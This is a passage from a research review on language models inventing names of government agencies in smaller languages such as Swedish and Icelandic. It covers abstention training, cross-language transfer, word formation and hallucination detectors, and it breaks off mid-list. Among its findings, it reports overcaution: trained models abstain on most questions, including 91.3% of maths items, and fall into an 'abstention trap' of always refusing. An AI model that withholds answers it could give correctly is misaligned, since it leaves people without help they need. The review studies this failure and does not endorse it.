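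Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, measured that loss. They tested a variant of R-Tuning that replaces the answer with "I don't know" whenever the model fails a question in all 256 attempts. They compared it with their own method, which uses *reinforcement learning*. In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores them, and training makes the above-average answers more likely in future.

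Wei and colleagues trained a model with a score of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained another version in which "I don't know" also scored −1. Suppose a model answers the same question twice, once wrongly naming Skuldrådgivningsverket and once saying it doesn't know. With the two-level score, both replies get −1, so training favors neither. With the three-level score, "I don't know" scores above the average of the two replies, so training makes it more likely.

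They trained the models on one set of English questions and tested them on four such sets. The figures below are averages for models that answered without search results, as the chatbot in the debt example does.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama, variant of R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Llama, "I don't know" scores −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
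| Llama, "I don't know" scores 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no extra training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen, variant of R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| Qwen, "I don't know" scores −1 | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen, "I don't know" scores 0 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

This is the best evidence for the fourth explanation, because the two kinds of reinforcement learning differ only in how they score "I don't know". The models almost stopped abstaining when it counted as a mistake, but abstained on about half the questions or more when it didn't.

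The cautious models also gave fewer right answers. Per 100 questions, the cautious Llama gave about 6 fewer right answers and 43 fewer wrong ones than the version that learned to always answer. For Qwen, the differences were 10 and 58. The proportional loss of right answers was greater on the hardest of the four tests, where each question requires several facts. Llama's share of right answers fell from 16.4% to 8.2% on that test, and Qwen's fell from 13.2% to 3.6%. If questions about Icelandic agencies are as hard for a model as these, it might fail to give half or more of the names it could have got right.

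The R-Tuning variant lost even more accuracy when the subject changed completely. On a school mathematics test, it abstained on 91.3% of the questions and got 2.4% right, while the original model got 83.0% right. The model trained with the three-level score got 84.6% right and rarely abstained, so it had not simply learned to abstain on anything unfamiliar.

### How much caution is enough

Wei and colleagues also varied the score for "I don't know" while keeping 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The second column shows how confident the model must be for answering to be worthwhile under each rule. These results are for Llama on a single test, this time with search results provided.

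| Score for "I don't know" | Confidence needed | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

With the first step towards caution, the model gives up about one right answer per 100 questions and avoids between seven and eight wrong ones. With the second, it gives up six more right answers and avoids fewer than four more wrong ones. Wei and colleagues therefore prefer a score of 0, but in their measure one wrong answer cancels exactly one right answer. If a false agency name does three times as much harm as a true one does good, the strictest of the three rules is the best.

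Training for caution can also go too far. *KARL* (2026) describes how models trained with this three-level score can fall into an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of answers contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and each such group makes abstaining more likely. Eventually the model abstains every time, so all the answers in a group get the same score and the model can't learn from them. The risk may be greater when training on questions about small countries, because a model that rarely gets any of them right would produce many groups with no correct answers.

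*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes a self-adjusting reward for training models that search for information. The reward for abstaining is higher on questions the model seldom gets right and lower on those it usually gets right. It also falls if the model starts to abstain too much overall and rises if it abstains too little.

### One model for different levels of risk

A municipality may want its chatbot to name an agency only when it is 90% sure, while a quiz writer may accept a guess. Ideally, one model could serve both.

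One approach, by Mehul Damani and colleagues (2025), trains a model to state its confidence along with each answer. We can work out the reward from the description of this method in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026). A right answer with stated confidence *c* earns 2c − c², and a wrong one loses c². If the real probability of being right is *q*, the expected reward is 2qc − c², which is highest when *c* equals *q*, so the model does best by reporting its confidence accurately. A separate program then withholds any answer whose stated confidence is below the user's target.

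He and colleagues wanted to use the t/(1−t) penalty to train the model to follow a stated target directly. An earlier team had tried this and found that the model behaved almost the same whatever the target was. He and colleagues traced the failure to a common step in reinforcement learning, which divides the scores in each group of answers by their standard deviation. Suppose half the answers in a group are wrong and half are "I don't know". At a target of 0.5 the scores are −1 and 0, and at 0.9 they are −9 and 0. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation turns both pairs into −1 and 1, so the model can't learn from the larger penalty.

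They left out the division. They also gradually scaled down the scores for high targets to stop the largest penalties from destabilising the training. This shrinks rewards and penalties in the same proportion, so it does not change when it is worth answering. When they raised the target from 0.1 to 0.9, a model with 4 billion parameters increased its abstentions from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight tests. The share of its answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the requested 90%.

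The method helped least with obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a checked version of SimpleQA, a model with 30 billion parameters got 8.3% of the questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it could abstain, the accuracy of its answers fell short of the target by 37 percentage points, averaged across the different targets. A model trained in the ordinary way, with no reward for abstaining, and one trained with Damani's method missed by the same amount. The new method made the model abstain more, so it gave fewer wrong answers, but the model was little better at picking out the few answers it knew. He et al. note that errors on such questions tend to come from missing facts, so controlling confidence can help less.

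Stronger models have done better. GPT-5-mini was right on about 43% of the SimpleQA questions it chose to answer, compared with 21% for o4-mini. Even so, most of GPT-5-mini's answers were wrong. If the names of minor agencies are like the facts SimpleQA tests, training a model to abstain would greatly reduce the number of institutions it invents, but the names it did give would still be unreliable.

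### Does caution learned in English carry over?

All of these training experiments used English questions, so they don't show whether a model that has learned to abstain in English would also abstain in Icelandic.

*Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* found that models encode whether they can answer a question, and do so similarly across languages. If training teaches a model to act on that information in one language, the habit could carry over to others. Zhang and colleagues also found that learning to express doubt on one set of tasks helped with others, and the three-level score worked on mathematics after training on factual questions. However, these results concern transfer between subjects, which may not predict transfer between languages, and abstention can carry over badly even between subjects, as it did when the R-Tuning variant collapsed on mathematics.

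Training a model to abstain could fail in two opposite ways. The model might abstain properly in English but keep inventing agencies in Icelandic, because it has learned to link doubt with English wording. Or it might treat Icelandic itself as a sign that it doesn't know, and refuse to name even the tax office. An evaluation that counted only invented names would miss this second failure.

A good test of whether abstention training in English carries over to Swedish would include both well-known and obscure agencies. Researchers could ask a model about the same Swedish public bodies in both languages, before and after the training, and count correct names, invented names, other errors and abstentions separately. If the training carried over well, the model would invent fewer names in Swedish but still name Skatteverket and other agencies it knows.

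### Helping without naming an agency

The obvious objection to abstention is that people ask because they need help. The woman who can't pay her bills gains little from "I don't know", and Majithia and colleagues warn that a model that abstains too often leaves people to find the information by themselves. The experiments above sort every reply into right, wrong or abstained, which makes the choice look starker than it is. Kalai and colleagues say they deliberately kept these categories simple, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* mentions other ways to deal with uncertainty, such as hedging, leaving out details and asking a question.

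Hedging alone would not help much here. If the chatbot said "It may be Skuldrådgivningsverket", she would still look for an agency that doesn't exist. Leaving out the agency's name works better. The chatbot could give her enough to get help by saying that the service she needs is called budget and debt advice, that municipalities in Sweden offer it free of charge, and that she should ask her own municipality for it.

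The developer should supply verified contact details, because a model can make up a telephone number or an email address as easily as a name, as the Australian fireworks firm discovered. A short list of general contact points is easier to keep correct than a full list of which agency does what, although a chatbot that can look up names in an official register could often be more specific.

The better a model's fallback answer, the more confident it should also be before naming an agency. Suppose, for illustration, that a right name earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, as at a confidence target of 0.75. If the alternative is "I don't know", worth 0, the model should give the name when it is more than 75% sure. If the alternative is a good general referral worth 0.6, and q is the probability that the name is right, the model should give the name only when q − 3(1 − q) is greater than 0.6,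 which means when it is more than 90% sure.

Existing tests may not reward such an answer. In the CitizenQuery benchmark, a reply that gives general information in response to a specific question can count as an abstention, while one that recommends consulting an expert counts as an answer. Majithia and colleagues also adjusted the expected answers to avoid unnecessary referrals to other authorities. That makes sense when the full answer is on gov.uk, but a cautious referral would then earn little credit for factuality. A test for smaller languages would need a separate category for such referrals.

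A general referral also has drawbacks. It adds a step for someone who may already be under stress, and it creates work for the staff who answer the telephone. A model that used it for every question would leave out names it can give reliably, such as Kronofogden for formal debt relief. The referral can also be wrong, for instance if the model sends someone to a municipality for a task that the state handles. The contact point should therefore be an office whose staff can redirect people, so that a mistake leads to an extra telephone call rather than a search for an agency that doesn't exist.

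## Does word formation matter once the amount of text is held equal?

Suppose a Swedish agency and a British one each appear in fifty documents of a model's training text. If rarity alone explains invented institutions, the model should invent a replacement for the British agency as often as for the Swedish one. If Swedish compounding also contributes, the model should invent more names in Swedish, or names that more people believe.

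Most Swedish agencies have compound names and probably also appear less often in text than British or American ones, so either factor could explain why a model invents agencies more often in Swedish. We found no study that compares equally obscure agencies across languages. Researchers have studied the broader question of whether models do worse in languages with complicated words even when the amount of training text is the same.

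### Complicated words or too little text?

*Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (Arnett and Bergen, 2024) compares agglutinative languages with fusional ones. *Agglutinative* languages, such as Finnish and Turkish, build words from a chain of parts that mostly have one meaning each. Finnish *taloissani*, "in my houses", consists of *talo* ("house"), *i* (plural), *ssa* ("in") and *ni* ("my"). *Fusional* languages, such as Spanish, tend to pack several meanings into one ending. The *-o* in *hablo*, "I speak", marks person, number and tense.

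Arnett and Bergen confirmed that models do worse in agglutinative languages. One comparison used 1,989 small models, each trained on one of 252 languages. They measured performance by *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. The gap remained after they controlled for model size and the number of training tokens. They then tested three possible causes of the gap.

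| Possible cause | Languages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens cut across the meaningful parts of words | 22 | The opposite of what this cause predicts: tokens matched the boundary they checked in 66% of agglutinative words and 53% of fusional ones |
| Agglutinative text breaks into tokens less efficiently | 63 | It needed 3.5% more tokens, but this did not predict performance. A second measure of efficiency explained a small part of the gap |
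| The models had less text, measured by content | 154 | With a correction for content, perplexity was 8% higher in agglutinative languages, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.077) |

The correction in the last row accounts for how many bytes each language needs to store the same content. This can be up to five times as many as English needs, partly because some alphabets use more bytes per letter. Files of equal size can therefore contain very different amounts of information. Arnett and Bergen used models whose developers had adjusted the amount of training text for this. They concluded that no language is harder for a model because of how it builds words, and that differences in the amount of text explain the gap.

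Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, dispute this. The corrected models also had different tokenizers and vocabularies and covered a different set of languages, and any of these changes could have narrowed the gap. A p-value of 0.077 is also poor evidence that there is no difference. If the two types of language were equally easy, a gap at least this large would still appear in about one of every thirteen repeats. As a cleaner test, Poelman et al. propose training two models of the same design on the same language and giving only one the corrected amount of text.

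Both studies class Swedish as fusional, together with English, so the gap between the two groups doesn't measure any difference between Swedish and English. The gap is more relevant to Finnish. The 1,989 models were also tiny, with at most 30 million parameters. Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza point out in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* that most evidence on this question comes from small single-language models or from translation models trained from scratch.

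A measure used by Poelman and colleagues does separate Swedish from English. In translations of the same European Parliament debates, they counted how many different tokens follow a given token within a word. The average was 2.1 in English, 3.8 in Swedish and Danish, 4.0 in German and 7.1 in Finnish. They suggest that more possible continuations make a model's task harder, and note that compounding languages such as German and Danish score higher than English.

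This fits the idea that compounding gives a model more ways to go wrong in the middle of a name. But Polish, whose words vary mainly in their endings, scored 4.7, so the measure does not isolate compounding. It also counts only choices made within a word, so it includes the Swedish choice between *-verket* and *-myndigheten* but not the English choice between "Agency" and "Authority" after "Debt Advice", which comes after a space.

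### Plurals of invented words

Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, used a test that linguists designed for children. They made up 30 nouns in each of four languages by changing the first consonant of real nouns, so that "cucumber" became "mucumber" in English. They then asked six models, including ChatGPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral, and 160 people, 40 for each language, to give the plurals.

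| Language | Speakers | Complexity score | People's accuracy | Models' rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 488 million | 0.41 | 95.7% | 1 |
| English | 1.5 billion | 0.29 | 84.8% | 2 |
| Greek | 12 million | 0.49 | 94.8% | 3 |
| Catalan | 8 million | 0.42 | 90.9% | 4 |

Five of the models did about as well as people overall. The sixth, an older model called BERT, failed in every language and is excluded from the main analysis. Spanish and Catalan have nearly the same complexity score, but the models did much better in Spanish, which has about sixty times as many speakers. The number of speakers predicted accuracy better than complexity did, scoring 278 against 291 on a standard measure of statistical fit where lower is better.

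Pantelidou and colleagues also report that if two languages have the same number of speakers, accuracy should be higher in the more complex one. This would count against the idea that complicated words cause errors, but four languages are too few to establish it. A formula that combines speakers, complexity and the interaction between them has four adjustable numbers, which is enough to fit any four language averages. The study also uses the number of speakers as a proxy for the amount of training text, although Catalan has a stronger presence online than its population would suggest. Finally, the study tested plural endings, which are much simpler than compounds.

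Evidence from more languages suggests the same about language skills in general. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had 53 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and scored how much of the meaning survived. The scores correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages that developers often use for training. English makes up 41% of those pages, Finnish 0.37% and Icelandic 0.038%.

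More text clearly gives a model better command of a language, but it is less certain that it makes the model's statements about the world more accurate. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) examined long answers from six families of open models in 30 languages and found no apparent correlation between the share of hallucinated text and how much of a language exists online. This conflicts with the higher rates that Thoresen and Smart found in smaller languages, but both studies relied on automatic detectors, which may work less well in some languages.

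### How well do models build words?

The compounding explanation assumes that models can build new words correctly, but in 2024 they often could not. In *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Circi and colleagues (2024) gave models a Turkish or Finnish root and a shuffled list of endings, and asked for the finished word. In a second version, they used an invented root and told the models what it meant.

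GPT-4 did best, but its accuracy was 43 percentage points below native speakers' in Turkish and 41 points below in Finnish. With invented roots, the gaps grew to 51 and 49 points, while people did almost as well as before. Accuracy in Turkish fell to nearly zero as the number of endings rose to seven. In a sample of GPT-4's wrong answers with invented Turkish roots, 79% were ungrammatical. Models did up to 20 points better when given the endings in the right order, so working out the order was much of the difficulty.

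These results are dated, because GPT-4 is far behind current models. Stringing seven endings together is also harder than naming an agency, which usually takes two or three parts and a familiar head. But newer models still have trouble with unusual forms. In *YallaMorph*, Reda, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 for more than 600,000 forms of Arabic words, such as the single word that means "and they write it". Accuracy was about 80% for the most frequent forms and 52% for forms that never occurred in a large reference collection. These figures count a wrong vowel mark as an error. Everyday Arabic mostly omits these marks, and without them the figures were about 89% and 71%.

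About 13% of the requests had no valid answer, and GPT-5.4 said so in only 12.5% of those cases. For example, Arabic *maktab*, "office", has no feminine form, and adding the usual feminine ending gives *maktaba*, which means "library". These requests resemble the question about debt advice, except that the Arabic form breaks a rule of the language, while Skuldrådgivningsverket is a correctly formed Swedish word.

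Models are also poor at noticing bad grammar in difficult cases. Burkert and colleagues had linguists write sentences designed to mislead models, and kept 100 for each language, half of which contained an error. In one Finnish example, a sentence about going to Thailand uses *Thaimaaseen* instead of the correct *Thaimaahan*. Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged only about 68% of the sentences correctly, when guessing would give 50%. Most of the models' mistakes were accepting faulty sentences. The sentences are much harder than ordinary text, but the result suggests that we can't rely on a model to catch a malformed name it has just written.

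### Good grammar and poor facts

If models build words badly, their invented names should be easy to spot. A Swede might well become suspicious of "Skuldrådgivningverket", which lacks the linking *s*. The compounding explanation therefore applies only to a model that forms words well but knows little about agencies.

That combination is plausible because a pattern takes less text to learn than a particular fact. A collection of Swedish text may mention Fastighetsmäklarinspektionen only a few times, but it contains an enormous number of compounds with a linking *s* and many names ending in *-inspektionen*. A model could learn the pattern long before it learns which agency supervises estate agents. The Irish translations are consistent with this, since the stronger model invented fewer nouns but a larger share of them followed the rules.

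Convincing invented names may therefore be most common in languages with a moderate amount of text. English has so much text that a model learns many of the facts along with the grammar. In the smallest languages, a weak model may learn neither, and its false names would often look wrong to native speakers. Swedish and Finnish lie in between, and Icelandic may join them as models improve. Nobody has tested this idea. A model strong enough to learn which agencies exist, as well as the grammar, would not have the problem.

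### Is "Office of X" just as productive?

One objection is that English phrases such as "Office of Debt Advice" are just as easy to form. English also has plenty of compounds, which make up 37% of the two-part English entries in a dictionary database that Baayen and colleagues consulted. Models also invent official-sounding English names, such as Claude Sonnet 4's "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau".

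Spelling may still matter. English writes "Debt Advice Authority" as three words that a model has processed separately many times. Swedish joins such words into one, which the tokenizer may split in places that don't match its parts. Miletić and colleagues suggest that joined spelling gives a model less information about the parts of German compounds. This could make invented names either more or less likely. A model that can't easily separate *Skatte-* from *-verket* may be worse at telling real names from false ones, but it should also be less able to recombine the parts into a new name.

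Another reply is that inflection spreads the mentions of a name over many forms. A Finnish name changes its ending with its role in the sentence. Maahanmuuttovirasto, the immigration agency, becomes *Maahanmuuttoviraston* in "the agency's decision", *Maahanmuuttovirastosta* in "from the agency" and *Maahanmuuttovirastoon* in "to the agency". *Analyzing Finnish Inflectional Classes through Discriminative Lexicon and Deep Learning Models* (Baayen, 2025) uses a dataset of 55,271 forms of 2,000 common Finnish nouns, or about 28 forms per noun. If a hundred mentions of an agency are spread over ten forms, the model has on average only ten examples of each.

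The Arabic results give this some support. GPT-5.4's accuracy on words without attached particles or pronouns was 59% for common words and 55% for rare ones, a small difference. The frequency of the exact form mattered far more. But the rarest forms also tend to be the most complicated, so frequency may not fully explain the effect. The forms of a Finnish name share most of their letters, and a model that has learned the endings can connect them. In Baayen's study, a simple model of word learning was very accurate on the Finnish noun forms it had trained on.

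However, inflection can't explain much in Swedish. Skatteverket, the tax agency, has only one other common form, the genitive *Skatteverkets*. Icelandic has four cases, but the name of its social insurance agency, Tryggingastofnun, changes only in the genitive, to *Tryggingastofnunar*. Where inflection does matter, it makes each form of a name rarer, which would be a version of the rarity explanation, not evidence that compounding encourages a model to invent institutions.

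### An experiment that could settle it

A good experiment would compare agencies that appear equally often in the training text but have different kinds of names. Belgium is a useful place to start because its federal agencies have official names in both Dutch and French, so the same agency can be compared in two languages. The pensions agency is Federale Pensioendienst in Dutch, with "pension" and "service" joined into one word, and Service fédéral des Pensions in French.

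Dutch and French are both larger languages, so researchers would also need to compare a smaller pair, such as Icelandic and Albanian. These two have similar shares of Common Crawl, 0.038% and 0.053%, and both use the Latin alphabet. Icelandic agencies often have compound names, while Albanian ones are usually phrases, such as Drejtoria e Përgjithshme e Tatimeve, "the General Directorate of Taxes". Adding Finnish and Swedish would show whether inflection matters, since both form compounds but Finnish has many more inflectional endings.

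The experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Choose an open model with searchable training text. For each agency, count the documents that mention it together with its task, including every inflected form and abbreviation. Count mentions in other languages too, since a model may have learned the fact there.
2. Match agencies across languages, for example in groups with about 10, 100 and 1,000 such documents.
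3. Ask the model who performs each task. Include tasks that no national agency performs, such as debt advice in Sweden.
4. Check every name against the official register and lists of former agencies, and sort the answers into correct names, other real bodies, invented institutions and abstentions.
5. Separately, give the model real and invented names and ask whether each body exists.
6. Mix the invented names with obscure real ones, and have native speakers rate how plausible each name is and guess whether it is real. Leave out any real name that a person already knows.

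Icelanders and Albanians may use a rating scale differently, so the ratings need to be compared within each language. The comparison should measure how much less plausible the invented names seem than obscure real ones.

The number of agencies limits what such a study can detect. Researchers would need about 700 independent answers per language to tell a 10% rate of invention from a 15% rate with reasonable confidence, but Sweden has only about 220 state agencies and Iceland has fewer. Asking several questions about each agency would help, but not as much as asking about different agencies. The Belgian comparison could use fewer agencies because each one appears in both languages.

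| Result when agencies have equally many mentions | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| The same share of invented names, equally believable in all the languages | Rarity is enough |
| More invented names in Dutch than in French, and in Icelandic than in Albanian | Compounding makes models invent more |
| The same share, but people believe the compounds more often | Compounding makes the names more convincing, not more common |
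| More invented names in Finnish than in Swedish, but no difference in the other pairs | Inflection matters, perhaps by making each form rarer |
| More invented names in both Icelandic and Albanian than in Dutch and French | Weaker command of a language matters, however it forms names |

Even matched languages differ in many ways besides compounding. Researchers could remove most of those differences by training two copies of a small model on Swedish text about an imaginary country. The first copy would see agencies with compound names such as Skuldrådgivningsverket, and the second would see phrases such as Verket för skuldrådgivning, "the Agency for Debt Advice". Both patterns are good Swedish, and the rest of the text would be identical. If the first model invented more agencies, the form of the names would be the cause. A small model might not behave like a commercial chatbot, so the comparison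 between languages would still be needed.

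## Can an invented name be detected?

A developer could try to catch an invented agency name before anyone acts on it. Software can compare several answers to the same question, examine the model's internal state, judge the finished text, or look the name up. We found no tests of these methods on invented institutions, so we have to infer how well they would work from how well they catch other false answers.

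Most studies rate a detector by its *AUC*, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

### Asking the same question again

The early methods assume that a model repeats an answer it knows but varies one it is guessing. SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, has the model answer a question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measures how well the answers agree. *Semantic entropy*, from the same year, sorts the answers into groups by meaning, so that "Kronofogden" and "You should contact Kronofogden" count as the same answer. If pₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the entropy is

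SE = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Suppose a chatbot answers the question about debt advice ten times. It names the invented Skuldrådgivningsverket four times, Konsumentverket three times and Kronofogden three times. The entropy is about 1.57 bits, which suggests that the model is guessing. If it names Skuldrådgivningsverket all ten times, the entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers about who collects taxes.

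Models sometimes repeat the same false answer every time they are asked. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) had Llama 3 8B answer each question in a standard test ten times. For about 12% of its false answers, all ten attempts were identical. They then trained models to vary their wording more, which made semantic entropy more useful for detecting hallucinations. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUC on trivia questions rose from 0.73 to 0.84, although ordinary fine-tuning alone raised it to 0.80.

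The problem looks worse in newer models. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 detection methods on seven sets of questions and four models, including GPT-5.4, usually with ten answers to each question. When the models got a question wrong, all the answers fell into one group between 39% and 99% of the time, depending on the question set. For GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.51 on finance and law questions answered from memory, which is no better than guessing.

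Newer methods also use the model's token probabilities. TopK, for example, combines the model's average uncertainty about each token with how much its confidence varies between answers. It scored 0.72 on the same finance and law questions. But TopK often failed too when a model repeated a wrong answer. Depending on the question set, 21 to 56% of these repeated errors looked more certain than a typical right answer. *BEACON* (2026) combines 31 signals and scored 0.82 on its own benchmark, where semantic entropy alone scored 0.60 and variants of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.58.

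Swedish word formation could make agreement checks even less useful for agencies. If the language makes one compound the obvious guess, the model may produce it every time, and the invented name would look as certain as a real one. Nobody has tested this inference, and it could be wrong, because an agency's task rarely determines the last part of its Swedish name. If the model's answers varied between *-verket*, *-myndigheten* and *-inspektionen*, the variation would show that it was guessing.

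Even then, the software has to count different names as different answers. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their numerical representations. Skuldrådgivningsverket and Skuldrådgivningsmyndigheten mean almost the same thing, so a method like this might treat them as one answer. Comparing the exact names would be safer for institutions.

A developer could also check a name with a different model, which would work if two models seldom invent the same name. The closest test involved software packages, bundles of code that programmers install by name from a public registry. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five recent models about 40,000 programming tasks each and found that 3.6 to 5.0% of the package names they mentioned did not exist. All five models invented the same 104 names. In an earlier study of 2024 models, however, 81% of the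 distinct invented names appeared in only one model's output. A second model would therefore expose many invented names but probably miss the most obvious guesses, which may include an agency name that follows the usual pattern.

### Reading the model's internal state

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for false names, dates and references in long answers. Several models wrote thousands of detailed answers. Claude Sonnet 4, using web search, then picked out each name or date and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information.

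They used these labels to train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state at each token. The probe calculates the probability that the token belongs to something invented:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here *h* is the internal state in one of the last layers, *w* contains a learned weight for each number in *h*, and *b* is a learned constant. The function σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. A name's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, so a high score at *verket* could flag Skuldrådgivningsverket even if the earlier tokens scored low.

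In a stronger version, they also trained small additions to the model itself. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B, with the detectors set to wrongly flag 10% of the real names and other correct items.

| Method | AUC, general questions | False items caught, general questions | False items caught, health questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 26% |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% | 65% |
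| Probe with additions to the model | 0.90 | 72% | 71% |

A probe works while the model is writing, so the software can stop an answer before the user reads the false name. When Obeso and colleagues tried this on short factual questions, the remaining answers were more often right, but meaningfully reducing the false answers also blocked about half of the correct ones. They don't yet consider the method reliable enough for practical use.

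The labels may cause a particular problem for small agencies. In training, Obeso and colleagues treated "not enough information" as "invented". An Icelandic office that rarely appears on the web could easily receive that label, and a probe trained on many such cases might learn to flag obscure bodies whether or not they exist. The labels contain other errors too, and a person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%.

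The probe also targets false names more than false connections between real things. If a chatbot tells someone to apply for housing allowance at Skatteverket, a real agency that doesn't handle it, there is no invented name to detect. If familiar word parts lead the model to process an invented name as a known one, a probe that reads the model's state could also classify it as known.

Companies rarely let customers read the internal state of their models, but a municipality could pass a commercial chatbot's answers through an open model that has a probe. When Obeso and colleagues used probes on text from other models, the AUC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text from the probe's own model.

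### Do these detectors work in smaller languages?

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The researchers asked four models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, for facts such as the capital of a county or the official language of a country. They then tested SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy and classifiers that read the model's internal state.

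In the smaller languages, the detectors' performance fell much less than the models' accuracy. On questions about capitals, the models' average accuracy was 64% lower in Bengali than in English and 66% lower in Urdu. The AUC of a detector trained and tested in the same language was only 6% lower in Bengali and 11% lower in Urdu. Datta and colleagues suggest that making a yes-or-no judgement about an answer is easier than finding the right word in a large vocabulary. The gap was smaller on multiple-choice science questions, where accuracy fell by 31% in Bengali and the AUC by 18%.

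The results depended heavily on the classifier's training languages. The table shows the average AUC on questions about capitals for a classifier that uses the model's attention, the part of its internal state that links tokens. The figures for English-only training are calculated from the percentage drops that Datta and colleagues report.

| Tested in | Trained in the same language | Trained in English only | Trained in all five languages |
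|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Bengali | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Urdu | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

A detector trained in English and used in Icelandic may therefore do little better than chance. The Latin alphabet might help, since performance dropped less in German than in the other languages, though it still dropped a lot. Datta and colleagues did not test any Nordic or Baltic languages.

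Training in Icelandic requires Icelandic answers labelled as true or false. A developer could produce many of these with little effort by asking a model which agency performs each public task and checking the names against the official register.

These classifiers could also help detect convincing compounds, because they use the model's state at the first token of the answer, before the model has generated most of the name. If that state already shows that the model lacks the correct name, how natural the finished name sounds doesn't matter. However, the wrong answers in this study were often real places, so it is unclear how well the classifiers would detect an invented name.

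### Reading the text

Other classifiers judge the text alone, so they work with any chatbot. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) presents one trained in 14 languages, including Swedish and Finnish. GPT-4o wrote questions based on Wikipedia passages, and 24 other models answered them from memory. GPT-4o then compared the answers with the passages and marked the false words. This produced about 64,000 training examples for an estimated $535.

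They used the examples to train mmBERT, a small multilingual model, to mark false words. They measured its performance by *average precision*, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector ranks false text above true text. mmBERT scored 84 in Swedish, 76 in Finnish and 85 in English. The best of three methods based on token probabilities scored 56, 69 and 64 in the same languages.

Training on all 14 languages together raised the Finnish score from 65 to 76 but made almost no difference in Swedish. On a separate test labelled by people, it raised the Swedish score from 71 to 75 and slightly lowered the Finnish score, from 81 to 79. A developer who lacks examples in one language can therefore often use examples from others, but should still check the result in that language.

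The classifier's weak point is that it needs the Wikipedia passage as well as the answer, as do the classifiers that Thoresen and Smart trained for 30 European languages. To check an answer about debt advice, the software would first have to find a reliable page on the subject. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes a system that finished in the top two in 11 of 14 languages in a competition to mark false text, and concludes that finding relevant text is crucial.

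*Multi-Hall-SA* (Ralethe and Buys, 2026) tested whether models can judge statements about public services without being given a passage. The facts came from the South African government's website in English, isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho. Claude 3.7 Sonnet altered one detail in many of the statements, making the same change in English and in the other language. In one false statement, the Department of Social Development issues identity documents, which is the job of the Department of Home Affairs.

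Four open models then judged which statements were false. The table shows their *F1* scores for statements with a wrong organisation or person. F1 combines the share of false statements that a model caught with the share of its flagged statements that were actually false. The last two columns show scores when the models also received up to five relevant facts from a database.

| Model | English | South African languages | English, with facts | South African languages, with facts |
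|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 84 | 68 | 93 | 87 |
| Aya-101 | 77 | 64 | 86 | 79 |

Wrong organisations and people were the hardest errors to catch in the South African languages, and the supplied facts helped most with them. For about 22% of the false statements, a model caught the error in English but missed it in the other language, while for only about 5% of the true statements, it accepted the statement in English but wrongly flagged it in the other language. If this pattern holds for Icelandic, a detector that seems strict in English will let more false names through in Icelandic.

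This is the closest any of these studies comes to public bodies, but the example involves two real departments, and the error is giving one of them the wrong task. A model could detect that error using its information about either department. It has no such information about an agency that never existed, which might make an invented name easier or harder to detect. The supplied facts also came from nearly perfect retrieval, so the last two columns show roughly the best that outside information could achieve.

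### Looking the name up

An official register offers a more direct test, because it doesn't depend on how confident the model is or how natural the name sounds. To check a name, the software has to go through several steps:

1. Find the name in the answer. Capital letters help with Skatteverket but not with *bostadsbidrag*, the housing allowance, which Swedish writes with a small letter.
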